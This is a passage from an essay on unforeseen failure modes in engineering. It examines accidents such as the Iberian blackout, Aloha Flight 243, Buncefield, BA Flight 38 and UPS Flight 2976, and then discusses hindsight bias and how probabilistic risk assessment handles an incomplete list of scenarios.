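The problem was excessive voltage. Voltage on a grid tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded, and operators hold it down with equipment that absorbs reactive power. Earlier that day, power on the grid had begun to oscillate. The Spanish and French operators took agreed measures that damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. The oscillations had also caused periods of low voltage, during which the Spanish operator had to disconnect some of its absorbing equipment.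 Staff switched this equipment by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of its capacity was connected.

At 12:32:57 a transformer trip disconnected 355 megawatts of generation in Granada from the grid. Those generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further, and more generators disconnected to prevent damage. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts a second later. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. The automatic defence plans worked by cutting off customers, which does not lower voltage.

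Only 24 seconds passed between the first of these trips and isolation, which is tight coupling, and a remedy for one problem made another worse. But the faults were not all trivial. The panel found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the system's needs, and that some conventional generators did not provide the required voltage support. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's judgement that the key phenomenon was ineffective voltage control in Spain. The blackout therefore illustrates interaction well, though it is a poor example of Perrow's purest kind of accident. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the first of its kind, but people may still have thought it possible beforehand.

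### When every safety device works

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, although no safety device had failed. Leveson reconstructs the accident from the Dutch Safety Board's investigation. Workers were restarting the plant after a brief shutdown to replace the reactor's catalyst pellets. During the restart, they warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets and gave off gas, so the pressure rose.

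Meanwhile the liquid in a connected vessel passed its maximum level. An automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas. The operators kept heating, the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices to release it, and the reactor blew up. The blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite the unit.

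A part-by-part analysis might well include "outlet fails to close" and "outlet closes by mistake", but here the outlet closed correctly, for the reason its designers had intended. Leveson argues that accidents like this are becoming more common as computers take over control, because software usually does what its developers meant it to do, and the mistake is in the requirements. She describes a fertilizer plant where a HAZOP produced 436 actions but missed a requirement to cut off the seal gas supply when another unit tripped. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

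A list can therefore include every way each part could break and still omit the next accident. That is a good reason to look beyond broken parts, as STPA does. An analyst who asked when closing the flare outlet would be dangerous could have found the Moerdijk scenario. The case shows that a list of part failures is too narrow, but it doesn't show that every list must be incomplete.

Moerdijk is not a pure case either. The safety devices worked, but the operators followed incomplete instructions and lacked training for the start-up. Everyone also believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell plants, without an explosion, so the dangerous reaction was an overlooked failure mode rather than an unknown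 one.

### The roof of Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 left Hilo, Hawaii, for Honolulu with 95 people on board. About 18 feet of the cabin's skin and structure tore away at 24,000 feet, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*. The decompression swept flight attendant Clarabelle Lansing out of the aircraft to her death, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed on Maui with the front rows of passengers strapped into seats in the open air.

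The aircraft was 19 years old. It had flown 89,680 times in 35,496 hours, an average of 24 minutes a flight. Short flights damage a fuselage because each one pressurises and depressurises the cabin, and repeated loading makes metal crack, a process called fatigue.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *Boeing 737-200* explains where the cracks came from. The skin was made of aluminium sheets that overlapped by about three inches. On early 737s, Boeing both glued and riveted the overlap, and intended the glue to carry the load. The glue was difficult to apply well, and some joints never bonded properly. Moisture, in this case from Hawaii's salty air, got into these joints and corroded the metal, which loosened the bond further. The rivets then had to carry the load, and cracks formed around the rivet holes.

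Boeing had designed the aircraft to survive a crack. Strips called tear straps divided the skin into panels about ten inches square. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to turn and open a flap of skin, letting the air out in a controlled way. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, about twice the distance between fuselage frames. According to Downer, this limit reflected an estimate of the damage a broken engine blade could do. Engineers were also confident that an invisible crack could not grow to 40 inches through fatigue between inspections.

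That confidence was reasonable for a single crack growing from one end. But the joint had a long row of rivets, and many neighbouring holes had their own cracks. If the rivets are an inch apart and forty holes in a row have cracks too short to attract notice, those cracks become a 40-inch tear as soon as the metal between them breaks. Something like this happened on Flight 243. The small cracks joined into one longer than the limit, and the tear straps did not stop it. Engineers call this multiple-site damage, and *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes* confirms that the original design did not account for it.

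Boeing's engineers had driven two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open safely, as predicted. They had also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights the aircraft was designed for, without producing a major crack. Flight 243's fuselage failed after about 60% of that number. The test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry building.

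The belief in the tear straps also meant that the thinnest skin was left out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft, because a torn skin was supposed to flap open where anyone could see it. The FAA notes that several tests and the fleet's record had seemed to confirm this assumption, but the omitted inspections might have shown it to be wrong.

Much of the official evidence counts against Downer's view that the accident was unforeseeable. Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970. Boeing issued an alert in 1987 that covered several joints, including the one that failed, but the FAA made inspection compulsory for only two of the others. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to find the damage. It also noted that Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s. A passenger boarding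 Flight 243 saw a crack in the aircraft's skin but told nobody.

Two beliefs proved wrong that day. The belief that Aloha's mechanics would find dangerous cracks was poorly founded, and people at both Boeing and the airline had reason to know it. There was far better support for believing that the tear straps would limit the damage if the mechanics missed something. Even so, engineers already knew about multiple-site damage and had judged it a minor problem. On that evidence the failure mode was underestimated rather than unknown, although nobody seems to have described exactly how it could stop the straps from working.

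### What a test leaves out

Downer uses the case to define an **epistemic accident**, an accident caused by a well-founded engineering belief that proves false. His argument for expecting such accidents, in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), starts from the fact that a safety test always differs from real service, often deliberately. Test pilots fly without passengers, and laboratories compress decades of flights into months. The testers have to judge which differences matter.

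Testers choose which conditions to reproduce based on what they already believe about how the thing fails. Boeing's engineers believed that fatigue depended on the number of pressurisations, so they reproduced that and left out age, salt and bad glue. They could have tested whether salt mattered only if they had suspected it, and that test would have left out something else. There is no limit to the number of things that might matter, and testers can control only a limited number of them. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance.

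A design and its test can also rest on the same assumption. Downer's example is Fukushima, where the estimate of the largest likely earthquake determined the height of the flood defences. The models that regulators used to assess the defences relied on the same estimate, so they could not reveal an error in it. Downer concedes that better seismology was available by the time of the accident, which weakens the case for calling the accident epistemic.

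The argument shows that passing a test is not proof. Downer goes further and says that epistemic accidents must exist, with or without Aloha, because some accidents come from false beliefs and even the best-founded beliefs are uncertain. That does not quite follow, because every accident so far could have come from a belief somebody should have questioned. The reasoning shows that epistemic accidents are possible, but only a real case can show that they happen, so the details of Aloha matter more than Downer allows.

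### Normal and epistemic accidents compared

Downer compares the two kinds of accident on five properties:

| Property | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone foresee it? | No | No |
| Where is it more likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Will the same accident happen again? | Probably not | Probably, until someone corrects the belief |
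| Does it challenge what engineers believe? | Rarely | Yes |
| Do engineers learn much from it? | Little | A great deal |

The last three rows follow from the causes. The coincidence at Three Mile Island might not recur in thousands of years, and engineers learned nothing new about valves from it because they already knew valves could stick. A false belief about metal affects every aircraft of the same design. For example, fatigue broke up two de Havilland Comets, early British jet airliners, within three months of each other in 1954. After Aloha, engineers rethought cracks and inspections, and Downer reports no similar accident since.

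The contrast is less sharp in practice. An important part of the Three Mile Island accident had happened before, in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and operators misread the situation, though without serious damage. Engineers learned little about valves from Three Mile Island, but they learned a good deal about control rooms and training.

Perrow and Downer disagree about the second row. Perrow thought that the aviation industry's use of exotic new materials helped make it safer. Downer expects new materials to bring new surprises, and credits much of the safety of airliners to manufacturers who were slow to give up aluminium. Records of failures in old and new materials could help settle this, so the two theories differ in more than how they label the same accidents.

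### What "cannot be ruled out" means

An analyst can prove that a list is complete relative to a model. In the fuel tank example, suppose the gauge can be in five states: correct, stuck, reading high, reading low or blank. Each of the two cut-offs either works or fails. An analyst can check all 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations in a few minutes and prove that, in this model, the tank overflows only if the pump runs past the full mark and both cut-offs fail.

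The proof is sound, but the model has no vent, so the proof will stay sound even if the real tank's vent gets blocked and the walls cave in. The same is true when the new additive gums up both switches. The 20 states included "both cut-offs fail", but nothing in the model suggested that a single cause could make both fail.

To apply the model's results to the real tank, the analyst must also claim that the model leaves out nothing that could lead to harm. Inspections, tests and years of service can support this claim, and some models have much better support than others, but no calculation inside the model can prove it, because it is a claim about the world. The "other" line that Kaplan and Garrick added to their table covers whatever the other lines leave out, but it does not identify any specific hazard.

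Engineers can defend the claim that unforeseen failure modes cannot be ruled out if they mean that no analysis justifies setting the probability of such a failure at exactly zero. The probability may still be tiny. The claim does not imply that any particular system is unsafe or that its list of failure modes has a gap, because a list may be complete even if nobody can prove it.

Searching for failure modes is still useful. In *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017) drew on more than 30 safety-related topics to build a checklist of possible causes, which they say cannot claim to be complete. But someone who reads "corrosion" on the checklist and realises that nobody has looked into it now has a specific question to investigate, even if other unknowns remain.

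Engineers can also watch for gaps between the model and the world after the design is finished. Holloway and Johnson's *Reducing Our Ignorance* calls for research on how to recognise when operation has violated the assumptions of a design. At Moerdijk, one such assumption was that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. Leveson suggests that a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have warned the company that this assumption needed testing again.

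### Objections

One complaint, which has some merit, is that the position is unfalsifiable. If a plant runs for 50 years without an accident, a believer in unforeseen failures can say that one is still to come. Perrow cited the DC-10 airliner's faulty cargo-door latch as an example of a normal accident that happened more than once. Downer replies that a single faulty latch does not make a normal accident in the strict sense, and suggests that it was an epistemic accident. If theorists can reclassify any accident that doesn't fit, no accident can refute the claim that normal accidents rarely recur.

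The narrower claim about proof is not a prediction, so a safe record is not evidence against it. To refute it, someone would have to show how an analysis could establish that its own model leaves nothing out. Because it is not a prediction, the claim also cannot be used to estimate how often unforeseen failures happen. It applies equally to a kettle and a reactor, so anyone who argues that reactors are the greater worry needs evidence about reactors.

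Accepting that some accidents are nobody's fault could also give companies an excuse, because every company will want its own accidents to be classed as blameless. Downer admits this and has no simple test for telling blameless accidents from culpable ones, though he insists that many accidents do involve culpable mistakes.

Critics also object that complexity and coupling are too vague to measure. Neither has a unit, and two experts could place the same chemical plant in different corners of Perrow's diagram. Downer concedes that "innovativeness" is also vague, but replies that people find the word "risk" useful even though it is vague too. This reply is weak, because a risk analyst can at least be asked for a number. Perrow's diagram also puts large aircraft close to nuclear plants, although airliners have become very reliable. The vagueness is a problem for anyone who wants to rank technologies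 by how many unforeseen failures they might have, but the claim that a list of failure modes cannot be proved complete does not depend on measuring complexity.

The most technical objection comes from formal verification, which uses mathematics to check every behaviour a model allows instead of a sample. For a small, closed system, this can be far better than testing. A proof that a piece of control logic never opens two valves at once covers every sequence of inputs, including those no tester would have thought of. Such proofs can remove whole classes of failure, and the vast number of combinations is much less of an obstacle when a computer can deal with them together.

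Ledinot shows what such a proof looks like for the cargo drone. A program calculates a band that contains every path the drone's speed and altitude could take from a given range of starting conditions, first in still air and then with wind. If the whole band stays within safe limits, so does every flight the model allows. The engineers still have to choose the maximum wind strength to assume, and the proof does not cover stronger gusts.

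## How many accidents come from failure modes that nobody knew

Nobody can prove that a list of failure modes is complete. One way to find out how often a gap in the list causes an accident is to check whether anyone had described the failure modes behind past accidents before they happened. The answer depends heavily on whose knowledge counts. An explosion can surprise the people who wrote a plant's safety report even though specialists elsewhere have known about such explosions for decades.

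### Toulouse and Buncefield

European law requires operators of sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to identify possible major accidents in a safety report. Two sites with such reports blew up within five years of each other, and neither report included the accident that happened.

On 21 September 2001 a warehouse of ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse, France. *Atypical Accident Scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues, 2013) puts the toll at 30 deaths and €1.5 billion in damage. The worst case in the factory's safety report was a fire in the stored nitrate.

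Ammonium nitrate had exploded many times before the Toulouse explosion. *DyPASI Methodology* (Paltrinieri, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2013) lists explosions at Oppau in Germany in 1921, at Texas City and the French port of Brest in 1947, and on a cargo ship in the Red Sea in 1954. Oppau and Texas City each killed more than 500 people. The triggers differed. At Oppau, workers were using explosives to loosen a caked heap of fertiliser, while at Texas City a ship's cargo caught fire. French investigators blamed the Toulouse explosion on a chlorine compound mixed with the nitrate, but the company disputed this. People had known for 80 years that a store of this material could detonate, though perhaps nobody had described that particular trigger.

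The second explosion was at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London, on 11 December 2005. It began with much the same faults as the hypothetical fuel tank in earlier sections. While a tank was filling with petrol, its automatic gauge failed, and so did the separate high-level switch that should have stopped the flow. Paltrinieri, Cozzani and colleagues (2012), in *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios*, report that a test the day before had left the switch inoperable, and that the contractor responsible for it did not fully understand how it worked. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which drifted across the site and exploded. The explosion killed nobody, but it injured 43 people and caused about £1 billion in damage.

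The worst case in Buncefield's safety report was a large fire in a pool of spilt fuel. Neither the industry nor the authorities had thought that an overfilled tank could cause a powerful vapour cloud explosion. Yet Paltrinieri and colleagues list seven similar accidents before 2005, from Houston in 1962 to Laem Chabang in Thailand in 1999. Two more followed in October 2009, in Puerto Rico and India, less than a week apart.

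The violence of the Buncefield explosion surprised specialists, because a petrol cloud in the open usually burns without producing such high pressures. Investigators later suggested that trees and hedges along a lane had sped up the flame. So people had overlooked a known kind of accident, though its severity was partly new.

### Searching the records for "atypical" accidents

Paltrinieri and various co-authors call such accidents **atypical scenarios**, meaning that they fall outside what analysts normally expect to go wrong, or outside their standard worst case. Common hazard analysis methods therefore miss them, or analysts leave them out without properly assessing the risk. The term covers both overlooked and unknown failure modes.

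In Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues (2012), in *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters*, the remedy was better use of existing records, with no new method. The group then turned this into a procedure called DyPASI. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, which has a fault tree on the left leading to a critical event, such as a leak, and the possible consequences branching out on the right. The analyst then:

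1. searches accident databases and the technical literature, using terms for the site, substance and equipment;
2. ranks the results by relevance and by severity, from near miss to disaster;
3. adds the missing scenarios to the diagram as new branches;
4. marks which safety measures worked or failed in past accidents, and suggests new ones.

For a generic petrol depot, the search found 10 records of vapour cloud explosions, which went to the top of the ranking. It also found 30 records of fires and other explosions and 27 of leaks, ruptures and overfillings. For an ammonium nitrate warehouse, the new branches included delivery of the wrong product and contact with an incompatible chemical.

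The procedure requires few resources and would have been worth doing at either site. But these trials are weak evidence that it finds unforeseen hazards, because the researchers already knew which accidents they wanted it to find. Without that knowledge, an analyst in 2004 would have had to decide that a 1983 explosion in Newark was relevant to a depot in Hertfordshire.

A search of records also cannot find hazards that nobody has recorded. To catch these, Paltrinieri and colleagues propose monitoring early warning indicators, such as how many past accidents a site considers when it reviews its safety report. They conclude that monitoring them would probably have prevented the Buncefield accident, but they had added some of the indicators after comparing their first set with its causes.

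### The Chemical Safety Board's count

Two explosions are too few to estimate a share. *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a U.S. Chemical Safety Board study of uncontrolled chemical reactions in American industry, covers a much larger set. The Board's staff searched more than 40 sources and found 167 serious incidents between January 1980 and June 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people.

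More than 90% of the incidents involved hazards documented in literature available to the industry. At most 16 could have come from unpublished reactions, and companies may have documented some of those reactions in private files.

The figure is very different by another standard, the US National Fire Protection Association's ratings of chemical instability, which run from 0 to 4. Federal safety rules used the ratings of 3 and 4 to decide which reactive chemicals to cover, but only 10% of the incidents involved chemicals with those ratings. About 60% involved chemicals that were unrated or rated 0, meaning normally stable. The ratings mostly describe a chemical by itself, but 36% of the incidents came from mixing incompatible chemicals. Most of these accidents would therefore have surprised a manager who relied on the ratings, even though a chemist could have foreseen most of them by searching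 the handbooks. The companies that the Board surveyed did not generally use the available handbooks and software.

As worded, the 90% finding covers hazards that were in the literature by the time of the study, so it could include some that were published because of one of these incidents. Even when a reaction has been published, someone still has to work out how the two chemicals could meet in a particular plant to foresee an accident. The Board also called its data limited. It had information on causes for only about 20% of the incidents, or roughly 33. More than 60% of those involved poor hazard identification or evaluation, which fits the view that most of the hazards were overlooked.

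### The ice on British Airways Flight 38

The clearest candidate for an unknown failure mode is the one that brought down British Airways Flight 38 at London's Heathrow Airport on 17 January 2008. The Boeing 777 was arriving from Beijing with 152 people on board. At 720 feet the right engine lost power, and the left engine lost power seven seconds later. The aircraft hit the ground 330 metres short of the runway's paved surface. Everyone survived, and the worst injury was a broken leg.

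Jet fuel always contains a little water. According to the FAA's *Boeing 777-236ER*, investigators estimated that this aircraft took on up to about five litres with its fuel, a normal amount. During hours of cruising at low fuel flow, some of the water froze into soft ice on the inside of the fuel pipes. When the engines needed more fuel on the approach, the faster flow swept the ice loose all at once, and it blocked the heat exchanger, which uses hot engine oil to warm the fuel and so protect the parts downstream from ice. Fuel entered the exchanger through more than 1,000 narrow tubes, whose ends stuck out about four millimetres and gave the ice somewhere to collect. Both engines had nearly identical fuel systems and the same fuel, so having two engines gave little protection.

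In tests after the accident, ice stuck to the pipes mainly between −5°C and −20°C, and hardly at all at −35°C. Engineers had assumed that the coldest fuel was the most dangerous, but a certification test at the coldest temperature could miss the problem.

The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the Accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport* (2010) concludes that the certification rules did not cover the build-up and sudden release of ice in fuel systems because "the risk was unrecognised at that time". Research in the 1950s had shown that water could freeze in fuel systems, but had not identified this hazard.

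Flight 38 had a partial precedent. In 1958 an American B-52 bomber crashed in South Dakota, killing three of its crew, after ice on the fuel pump screens starved its engines. But that aircraft had too much water in its tanks, while Flight 38 had a normal amount. Engineers had known about the failure mode for 50 years if it is defined broadly as ice blocking the fuel. But as far as the investigators could find, the build-up of ice from a normal amount of water, followed by its release, meets the strict test for an unknown failure mode.

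The investigators also compared data from 175,000 flights to see what was unusual about this one. According to the AAIB's *Air Accident Report 1/2010* (2010), it was the only one of 35,000 flights with Rolls-Royce engines to combine such low fuel flow in cruise with such high flow and cold fuel on approach. Yet in November 2008 another 777 lost power in one engine in conditions that 0.3% of flights shared, and the investigators could not fully explain why the other flights had not lost power too.

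### A known fault that Boeing judged harmless

On 4 November 2025, the left engine tore off a UPS MD-11 cargo plane during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed three crew members and 12 people on the ground, according to NTSB chair Homendy (2026) in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*.

A steel bearing, held in two metal lugs, helped to attach the engine's mounting to the wing. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that fatigue cracks had grown from a groove around the inside of the bearing's outer ring until the ring split in two. Boeing knew that this could happen, and in 2011 had written to airlines about four earlier failures of the same part, telling them that such a failure would not endanger a flight.

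There had in fact been ten earlier failures, the first in 2002, according to investigators at an NTSB hearing covered in Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). Boeing had heard about seven of them and the FAA about four, but only two were known to both. Boeing's engineers had calculated that if one lug broke, the other would hold, but both broke on Flight 2976. A broken ring could change how the lugs shared the load and damage them.

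In 2007 a maintenance company found a cracked lug on an MD-11 with only 6,058 flights. Boeing's letters to airlines did not mention lug damage. In 2014 Boeing asked to delay the first advanced inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260, and the FAA agreed.

The failure mode was therefore known, since the part and the way it broke were both on file, but the analysis underestimated its severity. McDonnell Douglas, the MD-11's original manufacturer, may once have recognized that severity. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a 1980 bulletin from the company had called failures of this kind of bearing ring a "safety of flight condition".

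Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed* (2026). As of July 2026, the NTSB's final report was still months away.

### Whether anyone could have read the warnings

Ten broken bearings look like an obvious warning, and the British sociologist Barry Turner thought that disasters usually have such warnings. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he studied 84 official British reports on accidents and disasters. He described an "incubation period" in which events that contradict people's beliefs about danger accumulate and nobody acts on them. One of his main cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people. Heaps there had slid before, and in 1963 a council engineer had written to the National Coal Board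 about the danger to the school.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argues that major accidents have warning signs and that better management could act on them. He applies this argument even to Three Mile Island. After a similar incident at Davis-Besse in 1977, engineers at the company that built both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it did not do so in time.

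Perrow and Downer reply that warnings stand out only after an accident. Every complex plant steadily produces odd readings, worn parts and worried memos, and most of them lead to nothing. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the few that mattered, but the people working at the time had to deal with them all.

Psychologists have good evidence that knowing the ending changes people's judgement. Baruch Fischhoff, who later co-wrote the study of the car that would not start, published the original experiment on this **hindsight bias** in 1975. Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened.

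Students who had not heard an outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. For a stalemate with a peace settlement, the figures were 12% and 27%. The students also rated details in the account as more relevant if they pointed towards the outcome they had heard. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and their estimates were still too high. Accident investigators also know the outcome when they judge the evidence, though they have far more evidence than the students did.

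Some warnings were real, even allowing for hindsight bias. The Aberfan letter is dated and names the school, so recognising it as a warning does not depend on a later judgement of how alarming things looked. An investigator's claim that a series of small faults "should have" caused concern is much less convincing.

The UPS case has evidence for both sides. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, and an FAA manager testified that about half concern potential safety issues and only 50 to 100 lead to mandatory action. Reports of a few broken bearings could easily be overlooked among them. But the cracked lug of 2007 was direct evidence that a broken bearing might damage the structure around it. An FAA adviser testified that knowing about the crack might well have changed the agency's decision, though she said so after the crash, and hindsight may have influenced her. A fairer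 test would mix the 2007 file with a hundred harmless ones and ask engineers who don't know the outcome which need urgent attention.

So Turner and Hopkins can be right that most disasters have warnings, while Perrow and Downer are right that the warnings were hard to pick out. To find out how hard, researchers would need to know how often similar warnings were not followed by a disaster. Turner's 84 reports cannot show this, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

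### What the counts support

Three of the four accidents described in detail here were unforeseen: Toulouse, Buncefield and Flight 38. If a failure mode counts as known once a description of it has been published anywhere, only Flight 38 was unforeseen. If even a broad description such as "ice can block the fuel" counts, none of the three accidents was unforeseen.

Four accidents chosen because they make good examples can't show what percentage of accidents come from unknown failure modes. The Chemical Safety Board's figure of 90% is much better evidence, and it supports the claim that when chemicals react out of control in American industry, somebody has usually already published the hazard. That is a strong reason to search the literature first. It would be a mistake to apply the 90% to aircraft or reactors, or to a new technology with little history to search. Paltrinieri and colleagues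 give carbon capture and storage as an example of a field where analysts have to rely on rare past events, experiments and theory.

How cases are selected can bias the counts in either direction. Failure modes that engineers identified and designed out do not appear as accidents, so the counts understate how often known hazards stay under control. Inquiries also tend to look for somebody who knew about the failure mode, and they often find one if there are enough documents to search.

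On the other hand, an unknown cause is harder to recognise even after it has caused an accident, so some of these accidents may be recorded as unexplained or attributed to a more familiar cause. At Heathrow, the ice was gone before anyone examined the fuel system. The investigators could rule out a fault in the engine controls partly because a maintenance recorder had stored the position of the fuel valves. The AAIB notes that the recorder would not have stored this if the blockage had happened a few seconds later.

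## How a risk assessment turns the list into a probability

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts estimate how often each accident scenario on their list will happen and add up the results. A regulator can compare the total with a limit, and an owner can see which improvements would lower it most. But a scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total, so the total can be far too low even if every figure in it is correct.

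### From a stuck gauge to an overflow

The calculation begins with **initiating events**, the disturbances that could start an accident. In the fuel tank example, one initiating event is the gauge sticking, which happens about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An operator walking away from the pump would be another, with its own frequency, but the gauge is enough to show the method.

For each initiating event the analyst draws an **event tree**, which branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. Each of the tank's two cut-offs fails on 1 in 100 demands and works on the other 99. Multiplying along each path gives its frequency:

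| First cut-off | Second cut-off | Result | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Flow stops | 0.099 |
| Fails | Works | Flow stops | 0.00099 |
| Fails | Fails | Tank overflows | 0.00001 |

The tank should therefore overflow 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years.

The 1 in 100 for each cut-off can come from a fault tree. Suppose the switch jams on 6 in 1,000 demands, the wire is broken on 1 in 1,000, and the valve stays open on 3 in 1,000. Any of these faults disables the cut-off, so the analyst adds the three probabilities to get 0.010. This double-counts the rare cases when two faults occur together, but the exact answer, 0.00997, is almost the same.

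The analyst then looks for the **minimal cut sets**. Each is a combination of failures that would cause the accident, but would not if any one of them were missing. The tank has nine, because the stuck gauge can combine with any of three faults in one cut-off and any of three in the other. The most frequent is a stuck gauge with two jammed switches, at 0.1 × 0.006 × 0.006, or 3.6 times in a million years. That is 36% of the total accident frequency, so an owner who wanted a safer tank would start with the switches. On a real plant, software does this for many thousands of combinations.

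Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the cut-offs fail independently. If one cause could disable both, the analyst has to add this common-cause failure as a separate cut set, which is possible only if the analyst has thought of the cause.

### Where the numbers come from

The gauge's 0.1 would come from maintenance records. If a company has 20 gauges of this type and they stuck 20 times in ten years, that is 20 failures in 200 gauge-years, or 0.1 per gauge per year. For the cut-offs, the analyst would divide failures by tests, so 10 failures in 1,000 tests would give 0.01. An analyst without local records would use figures from similar equipment elsewhere.

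Analysts have to use judgement even when the records are good. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) points out that a maintenance log does not always show whether a fault would have stopped the part from doing its job. A technician who writes "switch stiff, cleaned" may or may not have recorded a failure. Most events in a nuclear PRA are also rare, so the analyst has few cases to count.

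The frequency of a natural hazard is also hard to estimate when the event is larger than any on record. Siu uses the example of the Potomac River at Little Falls, near Washington, which rose above 14 feet on 12 occasions between 1932 and 2019. Starting from almost no prior opinion, the calculation gives 0.14 such floods a year, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 0.079 and 0.21. That estimate is useful for a 14-foot flood, but an engineer who needs the frequency of a 35-foot flood has no recorded cases to count, because the highest flood in the record reached 28.1 feet. The engineer has to fit a curve to the smaller floods and extend it, and curves that fit the recorded floods similarly well can give very different frequencies for a 35-foot flood.

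### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Engineers spent two decades trying to calculate the probability of a nuclear reactor accident before anyone produced a full result. In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford works, which ran plutonium-producing reactors for the US government, proposed calculating the probability of each link in the chain of small faults that could end in disaster. The attempt failed because the staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, the statisticians did not know the reactors, and the engineers did not know the statistics (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Fault trees, which engineers had used on the Minuteman missile, later gave the nuclear industry a better way to organise the work.

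The first full PRA of nuclear plants was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people over three years. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For the 100 reactors they expected in the United States by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. They thought the probabilities of serious accidents could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

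Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove they had considered every possible accident sequence, but they thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the overall risk significantly. The executive summary was less cautious in tone. It rated reactors and meteorites about equally likely to kill 1,000 or more people in a single event.

After hearings in Congress, the NRC asked seven experts, under the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bands were too narrow.

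The reviewers gave several reasons. Data were scarce, and the team had sometimes drawn a whole probability distribution from a few points. They had studied only two reactors in detail but applied the results to 100. They had also treated shared causes of failure inadequately. Other errors, such as giving operators little credit for improvising, overstated the risk. Operators had improvised during a serious cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. An industry reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13.

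Lewis and colleagues wrote that no event tree or fault tree can be complete in the mathematical sense. In their view, analysts need only show with reasonable assurance that the contributions they left out are small. Some of them thought that missing accident sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most, because reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years and precursors of any important missing sequence should have started to appear. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the panel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

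The argument from precursors works only if people recognise the precursors. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse included much of the sequence that melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in March 1979, six months after the review.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. According to WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the commission also said it did not consider the study's overall risk figure reliable. But the reviewers had called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using the method more, alongside the older rules, and in 1998 it issued guidance on using PRA to judge changes to a plant. NRC staff now weigh the calculated risk together with existing regulations, layers of protection, safety margins and monitoring.

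### The small leaks that older rules neglected

The best reply to critics of PRA is that it has exposed dangers that earlier methods understated. Before 1975, American regulators concentrated on a short list of design-basis accidents, especially the sudden break of a large coolant pipe. They reasoned that a plant able to survive the worst break could survive smaller ones.

When a large pipe breaks, the pressure in the reactor falls quickly, and pumps that deliver a lot of water at low pressure can keep the core covered. With a small leak, the pressure stays high, so those pumps cannot push water in, and the plant depends on high-pressure pumps that deliver less. Rasmussen's team followed both kinds of leak through their event trees and found that small leaks contributed more to the risk. Small leaks are more frequent, and a plant that could withstand a large break would not necessarily withstand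 a small leak.

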